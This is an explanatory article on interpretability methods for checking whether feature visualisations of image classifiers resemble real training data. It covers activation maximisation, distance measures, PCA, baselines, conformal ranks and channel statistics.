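# Checking whether feature visualisations resemble the training data: Mahalanobis distance, activation statistics and PCA projections

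## What feature visualisations are and what it means for one to resemble real data

Feature visualisation is a method for studying what the parts of a neural network respond to. A researcher uses optimisation to generate an input that makes one part of a trained network respond strongly, such as a unit deep inside an image classifier or the output for the class "bell pepper". The generated input, which is an image in most published work, is also called a feature visualisation. If the image for a unit is full of feathers, the obvious interpretation is that the unit detects feathers.

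*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) connects the method to neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Searching for images that strongly activate a neuron is more direct in an artificial network, because a computer can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the neuron's response. But the resulting image may look like nothing in the training data, which makes it unclear how well it explains the way the network handles ordinary photographs.

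### Layers, channels and activation vectors

An image classifier passes pixel values through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output. In a convolutional network, a layer consists of channels. Each channel slides one small filter over the layer's input and outputs a map of activations, which are large where the filter's pattern occurs. The final layer has one activation per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

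Averaging a channel's map over all positions gives one number. The list of these numbers for a whole layer is an activation vector, which we can think of as a point in a space with one axis per channel. Every image has such a point at every layer. A mixture of channels corresponds to a direction in this space, and a visualisation can target a direction as easily as a single channel.

### Activation maximisation, step by step

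Most feature visualisations come from activation maximisation, which keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image, the reverse of what happens in training.

The procedure starts from an image of random noise, x. The researcher chooses an objective a(x), the activation to raise. The computer runs x through the network, works backwards to find the gradient ∇a(x), which records how much a would rise for a small increase in each pixel, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that helps:

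x′ = x + ε ∇a(x)

where ε is a small step size. It then repeats the step on x′, and stops when the activation passes a threshold or after a set number of rounds.

In *Feature Visualization*, which underlies much current practice, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) list the common objectives: a neuron (one channel at one position), a whole channel, a whole layer, or a class. For a class, they got better results by optimising the logit than the softmax probability. One explanation they consider is that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to reduce the evidence for every other class. More recent work applies the same procedure to directions. *Probing the Probes* (2025) visualises directions that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "horse", and *SALVE* (2025) visualises the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few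 features.

The formula alone usually produces noise. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows a typical example from CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The image strongly activates the network's "bell pepper" output, and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained static.

### Why the bare objective does not keep the image near real data

The survey also gives the cleanest account of what is missing. Let p(x) be the probability density of x as a real image, and p(y|x) the probability that the network assigns to class y given x. An image that is both plausible and a good example of y should score well on the two together:

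log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x)

Activation maximisation on its own maximises something like the p(y|x) term and leaves out p(x), so it doesn't penalise images that could never occur in the data.

The omission matters more because an image can activate a class output, such as pepper, without looking like a real example of the class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had already shown this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They mostly used an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates images at random and keeps those that score higher. Within 50 generations, it produced images that looked nothing like handwritten digits but that a digit classifier labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. Evolving raw pixels was harder on an ImageNet classifier, but it still produced images for 45 classes with at least 99% confidence. When the algorithm built images from regular patterns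 instead, some contained a recognisable feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". They argue that an image can score highly with only the features that distinguish a class from the others, whereas a real photograph has all the features typical of the class.

There is also a more general reason. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that classifiers built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, almost always give confident predictions far from their data. Such a network is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and computes a linear formula in each. Far enough out in a given direction, the formula stops changing, so one class's logit typically keeps growing relative to the others. *A Unified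 Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this effect is limited for images because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, but these bounds don't make the classifier favour real images.

It is less clear why the result is so often static. Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand it, but they trace part of it to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

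### The usual constraints

Practitioners therefore add a substitute for the missing p(x). One option is to maximise a(x) − R(x), where R(x) is a penalty. A common choice of R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so is high for noisy images. Blurring the image slightly at each optimisation step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress legitimate fine detail, especially edges.

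With random transformations, the program slightly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each step, so only patterns that survive these changes keep accumulating. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps.

They combined this with optimisation in Fourier space. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). The program adjusts the coefficients of these waves instead of pixels, rescaling them so that all frequencies carry equal energy. Coarse structure then develops faster than fine-grained noise. This changes the path of the search but not its objective, so fine patterns can still form if the gradient consistently pushes towards them.

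High-frequency patterns do form in visualisations of newer architectures. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the Fourier method on a vision transformer to make ten visualisations for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The average spectrum of these images had far more high-frequency energy than that of ImageNet photographs, which they had not seen in older networks such as VGG. Their remedy, MACO, fixes every Fourier magnitude at the ImageNet average and optimises only the phases. Random cropping and added noise still matter in MACO. Removing them raised the class logit from about 5 to 11.7, but moved the images further from real images of the class in the network's intermediate layers.

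All these constraints are rough proxies. Nguyen and colleagues observe in their 2019 survey that most of them match only local statistics, so a "bell pepper" image may contain scattered shiny green fragments but no whole pepper. A generative model trained on real images can provide a far better p(x), but then it is hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator.

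Even with a perfect p(x), optimisation returns only the highest-scoring point, which in many dimensions can be quite unlike a typical sample. For example, if a sample consists of 1,000 independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable point is all zeros, but nearly every sample lies about 32 units (the square root of 1,000) from it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) call this problem typical-set mismatch in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue for sampling many images from a suitably tilted distribution instead.

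### Three things "realistic" can mean

People call a visualisation realistic for different reasons, which are easily confused. Its pixels may look natural, with ordinary colours, a photograph-like spectrum and smooth regions where photographs have them. It may produce activations inside the network like those that real inputs produce. Or a person may recognise its content.

Matching pixel statistics alone is weak evidence that an image resembles real data. MACO's images have ImageNet's average magnitude spectrum even before optimisation begins, when the phases are still random and no object is visible.

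An image can produce almost the same activations as a real photograph even though its pixels look unnatural and people can't name the object. The clearest examples are "model metamers", which are closely related to feature visualisations. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) also started from noise and adjusted the input by gradient steps, but their target was the full set of activations that one real image produces at a chosen stage of the network. The metamer's activations closely matched the original's, with correlations typically near 1, and the network gave both images the same class. When people sorted the images into 16 categories, they did little better than chance on metamers from the latest stages of all ten visual models tested, and many of the images looked like noise.

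Metamers also show that a claim that two inputs have similar activations is incomplete unless it specifies the layer. In these networks, two inputs that match at one stage also match at every later stage, because the later stages compute from the matched activations. They need not match at earlier stages, and generally did not.

The reverse also happens. Optimisation that starts from a photograph of a school bus can produce an image that still looks like the bus to a person but that the network labels "ostrich". The image has natural-looking pixels and recognisable content, but its activations, at least at the output, match another class.

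*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) compares visualisation methods and reports milder cases. In a map of the network's second-to-last layer, images from an earlier method, DeepInversion, fell among the real photographs of the right dog breeds, yet it was hard to make out a dog in them. VITAL's own images, which are optimised to match real activations, look more like paintings than photographs, but viewers could still tell what they showed.

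### A toy layer with two channels

Recognition is a matter for experiments with people, and one can compare pixel spectra directly. Resemblance between activations takes some statistics, which two channels are enough to introduce. Suppose that channel A responds to fur and channel B to eyes, and that five real photographs of dogs give these (invented) averages:

| Input | Channel A (fur) | Channel B (eyes) |
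|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Photograph 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Photograph 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Photograph 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Photograph 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Visualisation of channel A | 8 | 2 |

The mean of the photographs is 5 in each channel, so the mean vector is (5, 5). Variance measures spread around the mean. For channel A, the deviations are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3. Their squares add up to 20, and dividing by 4, one less than the number of photographs, gives a variance of 5. Channel B has the same variance. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 2.2 here.

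Covariance measures whether two channels move together. Multiplying each photograph's deviation in A by its deviation in B gives 9, −1, 0, −1 and 9, which add up to 16, and dividing by 4 again gives a covariance of 4. It is positive because photographs with more fur tend to show more of the eyes. The covariance matrix collects these figures, with variances on the diagonal and covariances off it:

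| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 4 |
| **B** | 4 | 5 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the axes to line up with the data. The first principal component is the direction along which the points vary most. Here it runs diagonally, with A and B rising together, and the variance along it is 9. The second is at right angles to the first, with A rising as B falls, and has a variance of 1. The total variance is still 10, so the first component accounts for 90% of it.

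The visualisation is at (8, 2). Real photographs reach 8 in channel A and 2 in channel B, so neither value is unusual alone, but the combination is. Its straight-line distance from the mean is about 4.2, exactly the same as photograph 5's. Photograph 5 lies in a direction in which real images vary a lot, so it is only 1.4 standard deviations from the mean. The visualisation is 4.2 standard deviations out because real images barely vary in its direction. A plot of the first component alone would not show that the visualisation is unusual, because it would land on the mean.

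The toy example also shows the problem with using the objective alone. If a(x) is the activation of channel A, then (8, 8) and (8, 2) get the same score.

### Which uses need similar activations

Whether a gap like that matters depends on what the picture is used to claim. Usually, the claim is that it explains what the unit does when the network processes real images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, argue that a visualisation can support such a claim only if the network processes it much as it processes real inputs. For example, a visualisation for a "cat" output should activate the units that photographs of cats activate.

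They showed that a visualisation can mislead when the network processes it differently from real data. They added a small circuit to an image classifier, including a unit trained to tell photographs from visualisations, which it did with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit routed the two kinds of input differently, so that an output could respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a doughnut. Manipulating the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way reduced accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The circuit was designed to mislead, but they also found that an unmodified network processes visualisations and photographs differently through most of its layers. A visualisation could therefore have natural-looking pixels and a recognisable subject, such as a doughnut, and still misrepresent what the output responds to in photographs.

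For someone searching for unusual behaviour, unfamiliar activations are not a defect and may be the discovery itself. The fooling images of 2014 were valuable because they lay far from the training data and models still classified them confidently. A constraint that kept every image close to real photographs would have excluded them. Fel and colleagues concede a version of this limitation in their own method, since exposing a spurious feature may require an image that departs from the natural spectrum. Zhou and colleagues likewise warn that a natural-image prior can miss evidence that is not natural but matters to the model.

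Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploration but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis. That seems right for images with unfamiliar activations. Such an image can suggest that a unit responds to fur, but testing this means measuring the unit's activation on real photographs with and without fur.

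## Choosing the reference images, the layers and the baselines

Every test of resemblance compares a visualisation's activations with those of a reference set of real images. Changing the set can reverse the result, as the two-channel toy layer shows. The visualisation of channel A, at (8, 2), was 4.2 standard deviations from the mean of five dog photographs. If the reference set is instead the three dataset images that activate channel A most strongly, say close-ups of fur at (7, 1), (8, 3) and (9, 2), the mean is (8, 2), the same point as the visualisation. The visualisation is therefore very like the images that most strongly activate channel A, though unlike a typical dog photograph.

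### Matching the reference set to the question

For a class output, the natural reference set is real images of that class that the network classifies correctly. Geirhos and colleagues leave out misclassified images because the class unit does not select for them. For their network, Inception-V1, this excludes roughly three in ten of ImageNet's validation images, and probably the more unusual ones. The remaining images are likely to be more alike, which makes a visualisation look further from normal. If the question is how the network treats the whole class, the misclassified images should stay in.

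The validation set has only 50 images per class. The training set has about 1,300, but the network has learned from those images and may respond to them a little differently. Either set can work, as long as the reference images and the held-out real images come from the same one.

An inner unit has no label, so its reference set is the images, or parts of images, that activate it most. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) chose ImageNet validation images this way and asked participants to predict which of two photographs would activate a channel more strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time after seeing visualisations of the channel and 92% after seeing its most activating photographs, which were meant only as a baseline. It is therefore worth looking at the reference images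 as well as comparing visualisations with them numerically.

Görgün and colleagues crop patches from the training images, rank them by the channel's activation averaged over all positions, and keep the top 50. They take at most one patch from each image, because overlapping crops of one photograph could otherwise fill the set. The ranking should use the same quantity that the visualisation maximised. An average over positions favours images covered in the pattern the channel responds to, whereas the maximum favours images with one clear instance of it.

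Some units respond to several unrelated things. One ResNet50 channel that Görgün and colleagues examined responds to both burritos and the bodies of dogs. The mean of its top patches would lie between the two groups, where there may be no real images, so a good visualisation of a burrito would look abnormal compared with that mean. It makes more sense to cluster the patches first and compare the visualisation with the nearest cluster.

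If the 50 top-activating images form the reference set and the next 50 are held out, the held-out images have weaker activations by construction. Splitting the top 100 at random between the two sets avoids this.

The loosest test is whether a visualisation resembles any training image, and its reference set is a random sample of the training data. This test is much easier to pass than the class-specific one. For example, a visualisation of "golden retriever" with the activations of a tabby cat would pass it but fail the class-specific test.

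Errors in the reference set also matter. Görgün and colleagues gave their method, VITAL, 50 reference images to match and scored the results by Fréchet Inception distance (FID), where lower means closer to real images. Adding 5, 10 and 20 images from outside the class raised the FID from 58.8 to 72.7, 86.7 and 113.3 respectively. These figures describe images optimised towards a contaminated set, so they don't directly measure how much contamination harms a test that uses the set for comparison. But stray images would also shift such a test's mean and inflate its estimate of normal variation, and the inflated estimate would make abnormal inputs easier to miss.

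### Treating real and generated images alike

Differences in how feature visualisations and reference images are preprocessed can be mistaken for differences in content, so the remedy is to prepare both the same way. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which studies a model that predicts brain responses, gives a simple example. Its optimised stimuli were greyscale clips of 64 identical frames, so the natural face pictures used for comparison were resized to 256 × 256 pixels, converted to greyscale and repeated over 64 frames.

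For image classifiers, the visualisations and photographs should match in size, cropping, pixel range and normalisation. For many ImageNet networks, the program takes pixels between 0 and 1, subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation. With the usual constants for red (0.485 and 0.229), a value of 0.5 becomes about 0.07. If the program normalises only the photographs, the network receives 0.07 for a shade of red in a photograph and 0.5 for the same shade in a visualisation. The safest routine is to save the visualisation as an ordinary image file and load it with the code that loads the photographs. This also shows whether rounding pixel values and clipping those out of range changes the visualisation's activations much.

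The size of a generated image can greatly affect how a network classifies it. Görgün and colleagues generated images for ResNet50's class outputs with MACO, which fixes an image's frequency magnitudes. The network assigned 29.4% of them to the intended class when they were 224 pixels wide, but only 2.1% when they were 1,024 pixels wide. This may be because MACO optimises through small random crops, so the whole image, shrunk to fit the network, may show patterns at a scale not used in the optimisation. It is worth scoring both the whole image and crops like those used in the optimisation, and cropping the photographs in the same way.

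A published picture may also differ from the image the network processed. MACO and VITAL both add a transparency map, which fades out regions that mattered little during optimisation. The test should use the image without this map.

A visualisation also depends on its random starting point, so one image per unit isn't enough. Görgün and colleagues made three per class, and Geirhos and colleagues made ten. A report should give the typical score and the range, not just the score of the best-looking image. The result depends on when the optimisation stops, too. For one of their illustrations, Geirhos and colleagues picked the number of steps that looked best, from 6 to 512, and remark that there is no principled way to set it. A test should use a number fixed in advance.

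### Choosing layers and averaging over positions

For an inner unit, the layers before it are the most informative, because their activations show which features produce the unit's response. At the unit's own layer, the optimisation raises the target activation by design, and later layers don't affect the response. For a class output, the second-to-last layer is a common choice, because the network computes the logits directly from it.

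A mismatch in the first few layers is weaker evidence against a visualisation than one near the end of the network. When Görgün and colleagues matched activations at one block of ResNet50 at a time, the early blocks mainly reproduced colours and textures, and the later ones added shape and structure. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a useful visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level features, but they expect it to match photographs in the middle and later layers, which respond to parts of objects and complex concepts.

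The activations should come from the network under study. Researchers often score images from several networks using one standard network's activations, but this measures resemblance in the standard network's feature space and can change the ranking. For visualisations of DenseNet121, Görgün and colleagues report an FID (lower is better) of 79 for VITAL and 93 for DeepInversion when they use ResNet50's activations. With DenseNet121's own activations, VITAL scores 0.27 and DeepInversion scores 0.20, so DeepInversion ranks higher.

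The largest layer in Inception-V1 outputs 802,816 numbers per image, from 64 channels with 112 × 112 positions each. Averaging each channel over its positions leaves 64 numbers, which are far easier to work with. It also prevents an image from scoring as unusual just because the dog in it is on the left.

But averaging hides how the activation is spread across positions. Suppose a channel for eyes has only four positions. A photograph with one clear eye might give 8, 0, 0 and 0, while a visualisation with a faint eye-like texture everywhere might give 2, 2, 2 and 2, so both average 2. This is a serious problem because repeated patterns are among the most common faults of feature visualisations. Recording each channel's maximum as well as its average would show the difference here, since the maximum is 8 for the photograph and 2 for the visualisation.

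### The ladder of baselines

Once the reference set and layer are fixed, researchers should also run the same test on inputs of a known kind. Each kind rules out a different explanation of the visualisation's score.

| Baseline | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Held-out real images of the same class | Any new image would score this badly |
| Real images of other classes | Any photograph would score this well |
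| Real images from another dataset | The score reflects a change of source, such as different cameras or cropping |
| Random noise | Any meaningless input would get this score |
| Noise with a natural frequency spectrum | The mix of coarse and fine detail is enough to produce this score |
| The unoptimised starting image | The score comes from how the program builds images, before any optimisation |

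For an inner unit, held-out top-activating images replace the images of the same class, and the top-activating images of other units replace the images of other classes.

The other dataset needs to be chosen with care. CIFAR-10 images, for example, are 32 pixels wide and become very blurred when enlarged to 224 pixels, so their activations in an ImageNet classifier may be unusual because of the blur alone.

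Noise isn't a fully neutral baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) examines attribution methods, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. Researchers often test these methods by replacing pixels with uninformative filler, such as noise, a constant colour, shuffled patches, or a version of the image that keeps only part of its spectrum. When Picard and colleagues gave networks images made entirely of filler, the networks still confidently predicted classes for most types of filler. Noise can therefore activate class-related features, and its score shouldn't serve as a zero point. Its score isn't the worst possible one either. Optimisation can drive some activations far above ordinary levels, so a visualisation may well lie further from the photographs than noise does.

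Noise with a natural spectrum combines the average Fourier magnitudes of many photographs with random phases. Fel and colleagues start MACO from such an image, so the last two baselines in the table are practically the same for that method. If a MACO visualisation scores no better than this noise at some layer, the optimisation has not brought it closer to real images at that layer.

### Reporting a result against the baselines

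A distance is hard to interpret without baselines, mainly because the distance of a typical real image from the mean depends on the number of channels in the layer. Suppose that a layer's channels vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. With 64 channels, a typical real image lies about 8 units from the mean (the square root of 64), so a distance of 45 would be extremely unusual. With 2,048 channels, as in ResNet50's second-to-last layer, a typical real image lies about 45 units from the mean.

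Similarity scores have the same problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some popular measures of how similarly two networks represent the same inputs give clearly positive scores even for unrelated representations. These chance scores grow with the width of the layers relative to the number of inputs. The paper uses the measures to compare networks, not to compare visualisations with photographs.

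One solution is a normalised score, which uses two of the baselines as a ruler. Let d_vis be the visualisation's distance from the reference set, d_same the average distance of held-out images of the same class, and d_diff the average distance of images of other classes:

normalised distance = (d_vis − d_same) / (d_diff − d_same)

An average image of the same class scores 0 and an average image of another class scores 1. For example, if the distance is 20 for the same class, 30 for other classes and 45 for the visualisation, the score is (45 − 20)/(30 − 20) = 2.5. The visualisation is then much further out than photographs of the wrong class. Geirhos and colleagues reverse the scale when they plot similarity layer by layer, with 1 for the same class and 0 for different classes, so the same visualisation would score −1.5.

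The score depends heavily on the denominator. If the class is a breed of terrier and the "other classes" are other terriers, d_diff might be only 22, and the same visualisation would score 12.5. Choosing the other classes at random avoids this, and the report should list them. In layers that barely separate classes, the denominator is close to zero and the score becomes meaningless, so Geirhos and colleagues dropped layers where their two baselines differed by less than 0.01.

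The normalised score also ignores how much real images vary. If same-class distances run from 18 to 22, a distance of 30 is remarkable, but if they run from 5 to 50 it is not. The empirical rank deals with this. Take n held-out real images, count the number k that score at least as extremely as the visualisation, and compute

rank = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

If none of 200 held-out images is as far out as the visualisation, the rank is 1/201, or about 0.005. The added 1s count the visualisation itself. If it were just another image from the same source, it would be equally likely to fall at any of the 201 places in the order, so it would come first about once in 201 times. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) sets out this argument for outlier detection in general. The argument requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the held-out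 images must not be used to build the score, because images used to fit a covariance matrix get Mahalanobis distances that are too small.

A rank of 0.005 describes how rarely a real image would look so extreme on this measure, not how likely the visualisation is to be realistic. The rank also has a floor, so with 200 held-out images, a visualisation at a distance of 45 and one at 4,500 both get 0.005 if every real image is closer than 45. The normalised score is therefore needed alongside the rank to show how far the visualisation lies beyond the real images.

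"Extreme" may need to include unusually small distances as well as unusually large ones. An image can be suspiciously close to the mean, like the all-zeros point in the earlier example of 1,000 independent numbers. That point would look normal if the rank counted only larger distances.

The false-alarm rate depends on which images are in the held-out set. A rule that flags any rank of 0.05 or less has a false-alarm rate of about 5% on average over many possible held-out sets. For sets of 200 images, the true rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Bates and colleagues point out that someone with an unlucky set would carry its error into every later test.

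### Testing many units and layers

If a researcher tested visualisations of 1,000 units with that rule, it would flag about 50 even if all of them were as ordinary as real images. The simplest correction is to divide the cut-off by the number of tests, which gives 0.00005, but a rank can only get that low with at least 19,999 held-out images.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases. The researcher sorts the m ranks from smallest to largest, finds the largest position j at which the rank is no greater than 0.05 × j/m, and flags the first j cases.

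The floor on the ranks also limits how few cases this procedure can flag. Deng and Fu (2026) give the minimum in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*. With 1,000 tests and 200 held-out images, the lowest possible rank of 0.005 meets the threshold only from position 100 onwards, so the procedure flags either at least 100 cases or none. If 60 of the visualisations were highly abnormal and the rest ordinary, it could easily flag none of them. With 1,999 held-out images, the minimum falls to 10. Adding a random amount to each rank can smooth the steps between possible values and sometimes allows more discoveries, but Deng and Fu find that it is not a general substitute for more held-out data.

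Tests that share one held-out set are also dependent, because the same images determine every rank. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this dependence, and Bates and colleagues work out its effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average. But the false-alarm rate of Fisher's method, which combines many ranks into a single test of a whole batch, rises from the intended 5% to about 20% when there are three times as many tests as held-out images.

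Testing one image at 138 layers needs a different approach from testing 138 images. With so many layers, a researcher can nearly always find one where the image seems abnormal and another where it seems fine. The same problem arises when people report the highest similarity over many pairs of layers, and Gröger and colleagues solve it by applying the same selection to the baseline. For visualisations, that would mean putting the scores from all layers on a common scale, finding each held-out photograph's most extreme score across layers, and ranking the visualisation's most extreme score among those. This gives one rank for the image that already accounts for the search across layers.

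## Comparing activation strength and channel statistics

The simplest test uses one number per image, the activation of the target unit. The researcher runs real images through the network, records this activation for each, and finds where the visualisation's activation falls in the distribution. The best reference set for this test is a whole dataset, or a large random sample of it, because it shows the full range of responses that real images produce.

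One way to express the result is as a percentile, the share of real images that activate the unit less strongly than the visualisation does. Another is a ratio to the strongest real image:

strength ratio = a_vis / a_max

If the strongest of 50,000 photographs gives an activation of 6 and the visualisation gives 48, the visualisation has a strength ratio of 8 and ranks above every photograph. An activation of 6.1 would give the same percentile, so the percentile provides little information about most successful visualisations. It is more useful for detecting failures. If a visualisation is at the 90th percentile, a tenth of the photographs give stronger activations, which suggests that the optimisation stopped too early or that a constraint was too strict.

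The maximum tends to rise with the number of images, so a ratio means little unless the report gives the dataset and its size. The ratio also assumes that zero is a natural starting point, which isn't always true. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the zero of a logit is arbitrary. A channel's values before the ReLU can be mostly negative, too. Suppose that a channel's median over real images is −3, its maximum is 1 and the visualisation reaches 9. The strength ratio is 9, but the visualisation is only three times as far above the median as the strongest photograph is:

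(a_vis − a_median) / (a_max − a_median) = (9 + 3) / (1 + 3) = 3

### How strongly visualisations activate their units

In the best-known measurement, reported in an appendix to their study, Borowski and colleagues visualised 45 channels of Inception-V1 with the method of Olah and colleagues. The visualisations almost always activated their channels about ten times as strongly as natural images did. The natural images were the 200 out of 50,000 that activated each channel most strongly, so the gap to an ordinary photograph would be larger. The activations were averaged over all positions and taken before the ReLU, so the factor of ten depends partly on where zero falls on the activation scale.

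Some researchers require visualisations to activate the unit strongly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine networks and found that settings tuned for Inception-V1 did not work well for the others. They therefore ran each optimisation for at least 2,500 steps and searched for the largest diversity penalty (a term that makes the images for one unit differ from each other) at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any natural image. This rules out failed optimisations and makes the networks easier to compare, but it also means that every visualisation's activation lies at or beyond the upper end of the range for natural images.

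Borowski and colleagues removed the excess activation by stopping the optimisation once the activation roughly matched that of the natural images. The resulting "limited" images looked no more natural than the ordinary visualisations, had much less colour contrast and showed hardly any meaningful features. An image can therefore pass the activation test without resembling real data in any other obvious way. However, early stopping may leave an image unfinished, so other ways of matching the activation could give better pictures.

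Zhou and colleagues mathematically compare two ways of shifting the distribution of natural images towards higher activation. One discards every image below an activation threshold, and the other gives each image a weight that grows exponentially with its activation. When both reach the same average activation, the weighted distribution is never further from the original than the thresholded one in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

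They also ran a two-dimensional toy example and measured total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. At an average activation of 6, the distance from the original was 0.42 with the threshold and 0.31 with the weights. At an average of 7, the distances were 0.62 and 0.51. Stronger activation therefore moved both distributions further from natural images, but the distance did not depend on activation alone.

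### Whether the images help people predict activations

Borowski and colleagues mainly tested how useful the visualisations were to people. Participants chose between two photographs from opposite extremes of a channel's activations. Beside these were nine reference images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The reference images were either visualisations or photographs, and some trials had none.

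The first experiment tested ten people who were familiar with convolutional networks and produced the earlier figures of 92% for photographs and 82% for visualisations. Participants also answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than chance (50%). The second experiment tested 23 people, 13 of them without this background, on 80 channels. Accuracy was 91% with photographs and 72% with visualisations, and the experts did no better than the others. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a visualisation.

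Participants saw the fully optimised visualisations, not the limited ones, so the study can't show whether the excess activation caused the gap. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the gap could arise because, as they found, the network processes the two kinds of image differently. A simpler explanation is that the reference photographs came from the same extreme group as the photographs participants had to judge. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, but reply that such explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural inputs.

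The result has held up in later experiments with the same task. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, repeated the task online with 130 participants per condition, who scored 84% with photographs and 65% with visualisations. The advantage of photographs disappeared when they changed what participants had to predict. In the new task, participants saw one photograph twice, with a plain square covering a different part each time, and chose the version they thought activated the unit more strongly. Accuracy was about 67% with either kind of reference image and 60% with none.

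In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues found the same advantage for photographs in all seven networks for which they made visualisations. For two of these networks, they also had participants judge slightly less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy with visualisations fell close to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. The units' activations had a single peak and a smooth tail, so there was no sign that photographs at the 99th percentile formed a separate group. These experiments measured how useful the images were to participants, not how closely the visualisations resembled photographs, but they suggest that an image that activates a unit far above the real maximum is a poor guide to the unit's response even slightly below that maximum.

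### Statistics of the other channels

The target activation gives little information about the rest of the layer, so the other channels have to be measured separately. For each channel, the program can record the mean and variance of the activations over positions, and the share of positions where the activation is zero. A high mean with a low variance indicates a feature spread evenly over the image, while a high variance indicates one concentrated in a few places. The share of zeros shows how much of the image lacks the feature. This measure works well after a ReLU, but many newer networks use smoother functions that rarely output exactly zero, so for those it is better to count values below a small threshold.

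For the layer as a whole, the usual summary is the norm, or length, of the activation vector. If m_c is the mean activation of channel c, the norm is

‖m‖ = √(m₁² + m₂² + … )

In the toy layer with channels for fur and eyes, the visualisation at (8, 2) has a norm of 8.2, well within the photographs' range of 2.8 to 11.3. An image at (2, 8) would have the same norm, because the norm measures the overall strength of the response but not which channels produce it.

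Research on detecting out-of-distribution photographs has found that simple channel statistics carry a good deal of information. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) summarises each channel in a convolutional layer by its maximum, its minimum or the fraction of it that is active. In a two-dimensional map of these summaries for a network trained on CIFAR-10, images formed compact, well-separated clusters by class. If a visualisation's channel statistics fall outside the cluster for its class, it is therefore unusual in a way that matters for classification, at least in a network like this one.

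To put different channels on a common scale, we can use the standardised difference:

z_c = (s_c − μ_c) / σ_c

Here s_c is the visualisation's value of some statistic for channel c, and μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of that statistic over the reference images. For example, an eye channel might be zero at 70% of positions in the average photograph, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but at only 35% of positions in the visualisation. Then z_c is (35 − 70)/10 = −3.5, which means the visualisation has eye-like patterns in far more places than photographs do.

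A layer with 2,048 channels will produce some large differences by chance. If each statistic followed a normal distribution, about 93 channels would lie more than 2 standard deviations from the mean even for an ordinary photograph. The visualisation's count of such channels should therefore be ranked against the counts for held-out photographs. This count should exclude the target channel, which the optimisation deliberately raised.

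Standardised differences are less reliable for skewed statistics. A channel that is inactive for nearly all reference images has a tiny standard deviation, so even a slight response gives a very large z_c. Researchers can drop such channels, use ranks or transform the values before standardising them. *COMBOOD* (2026), another method for detecting out-of-distribution images, transforms the highest and lowest values entering each activation layer. It uses a Yeo-Johnson transform, which stretches or compresses a scale to make a distribution more symmetric, and then standardises the result, with both steps fitted to the training data.

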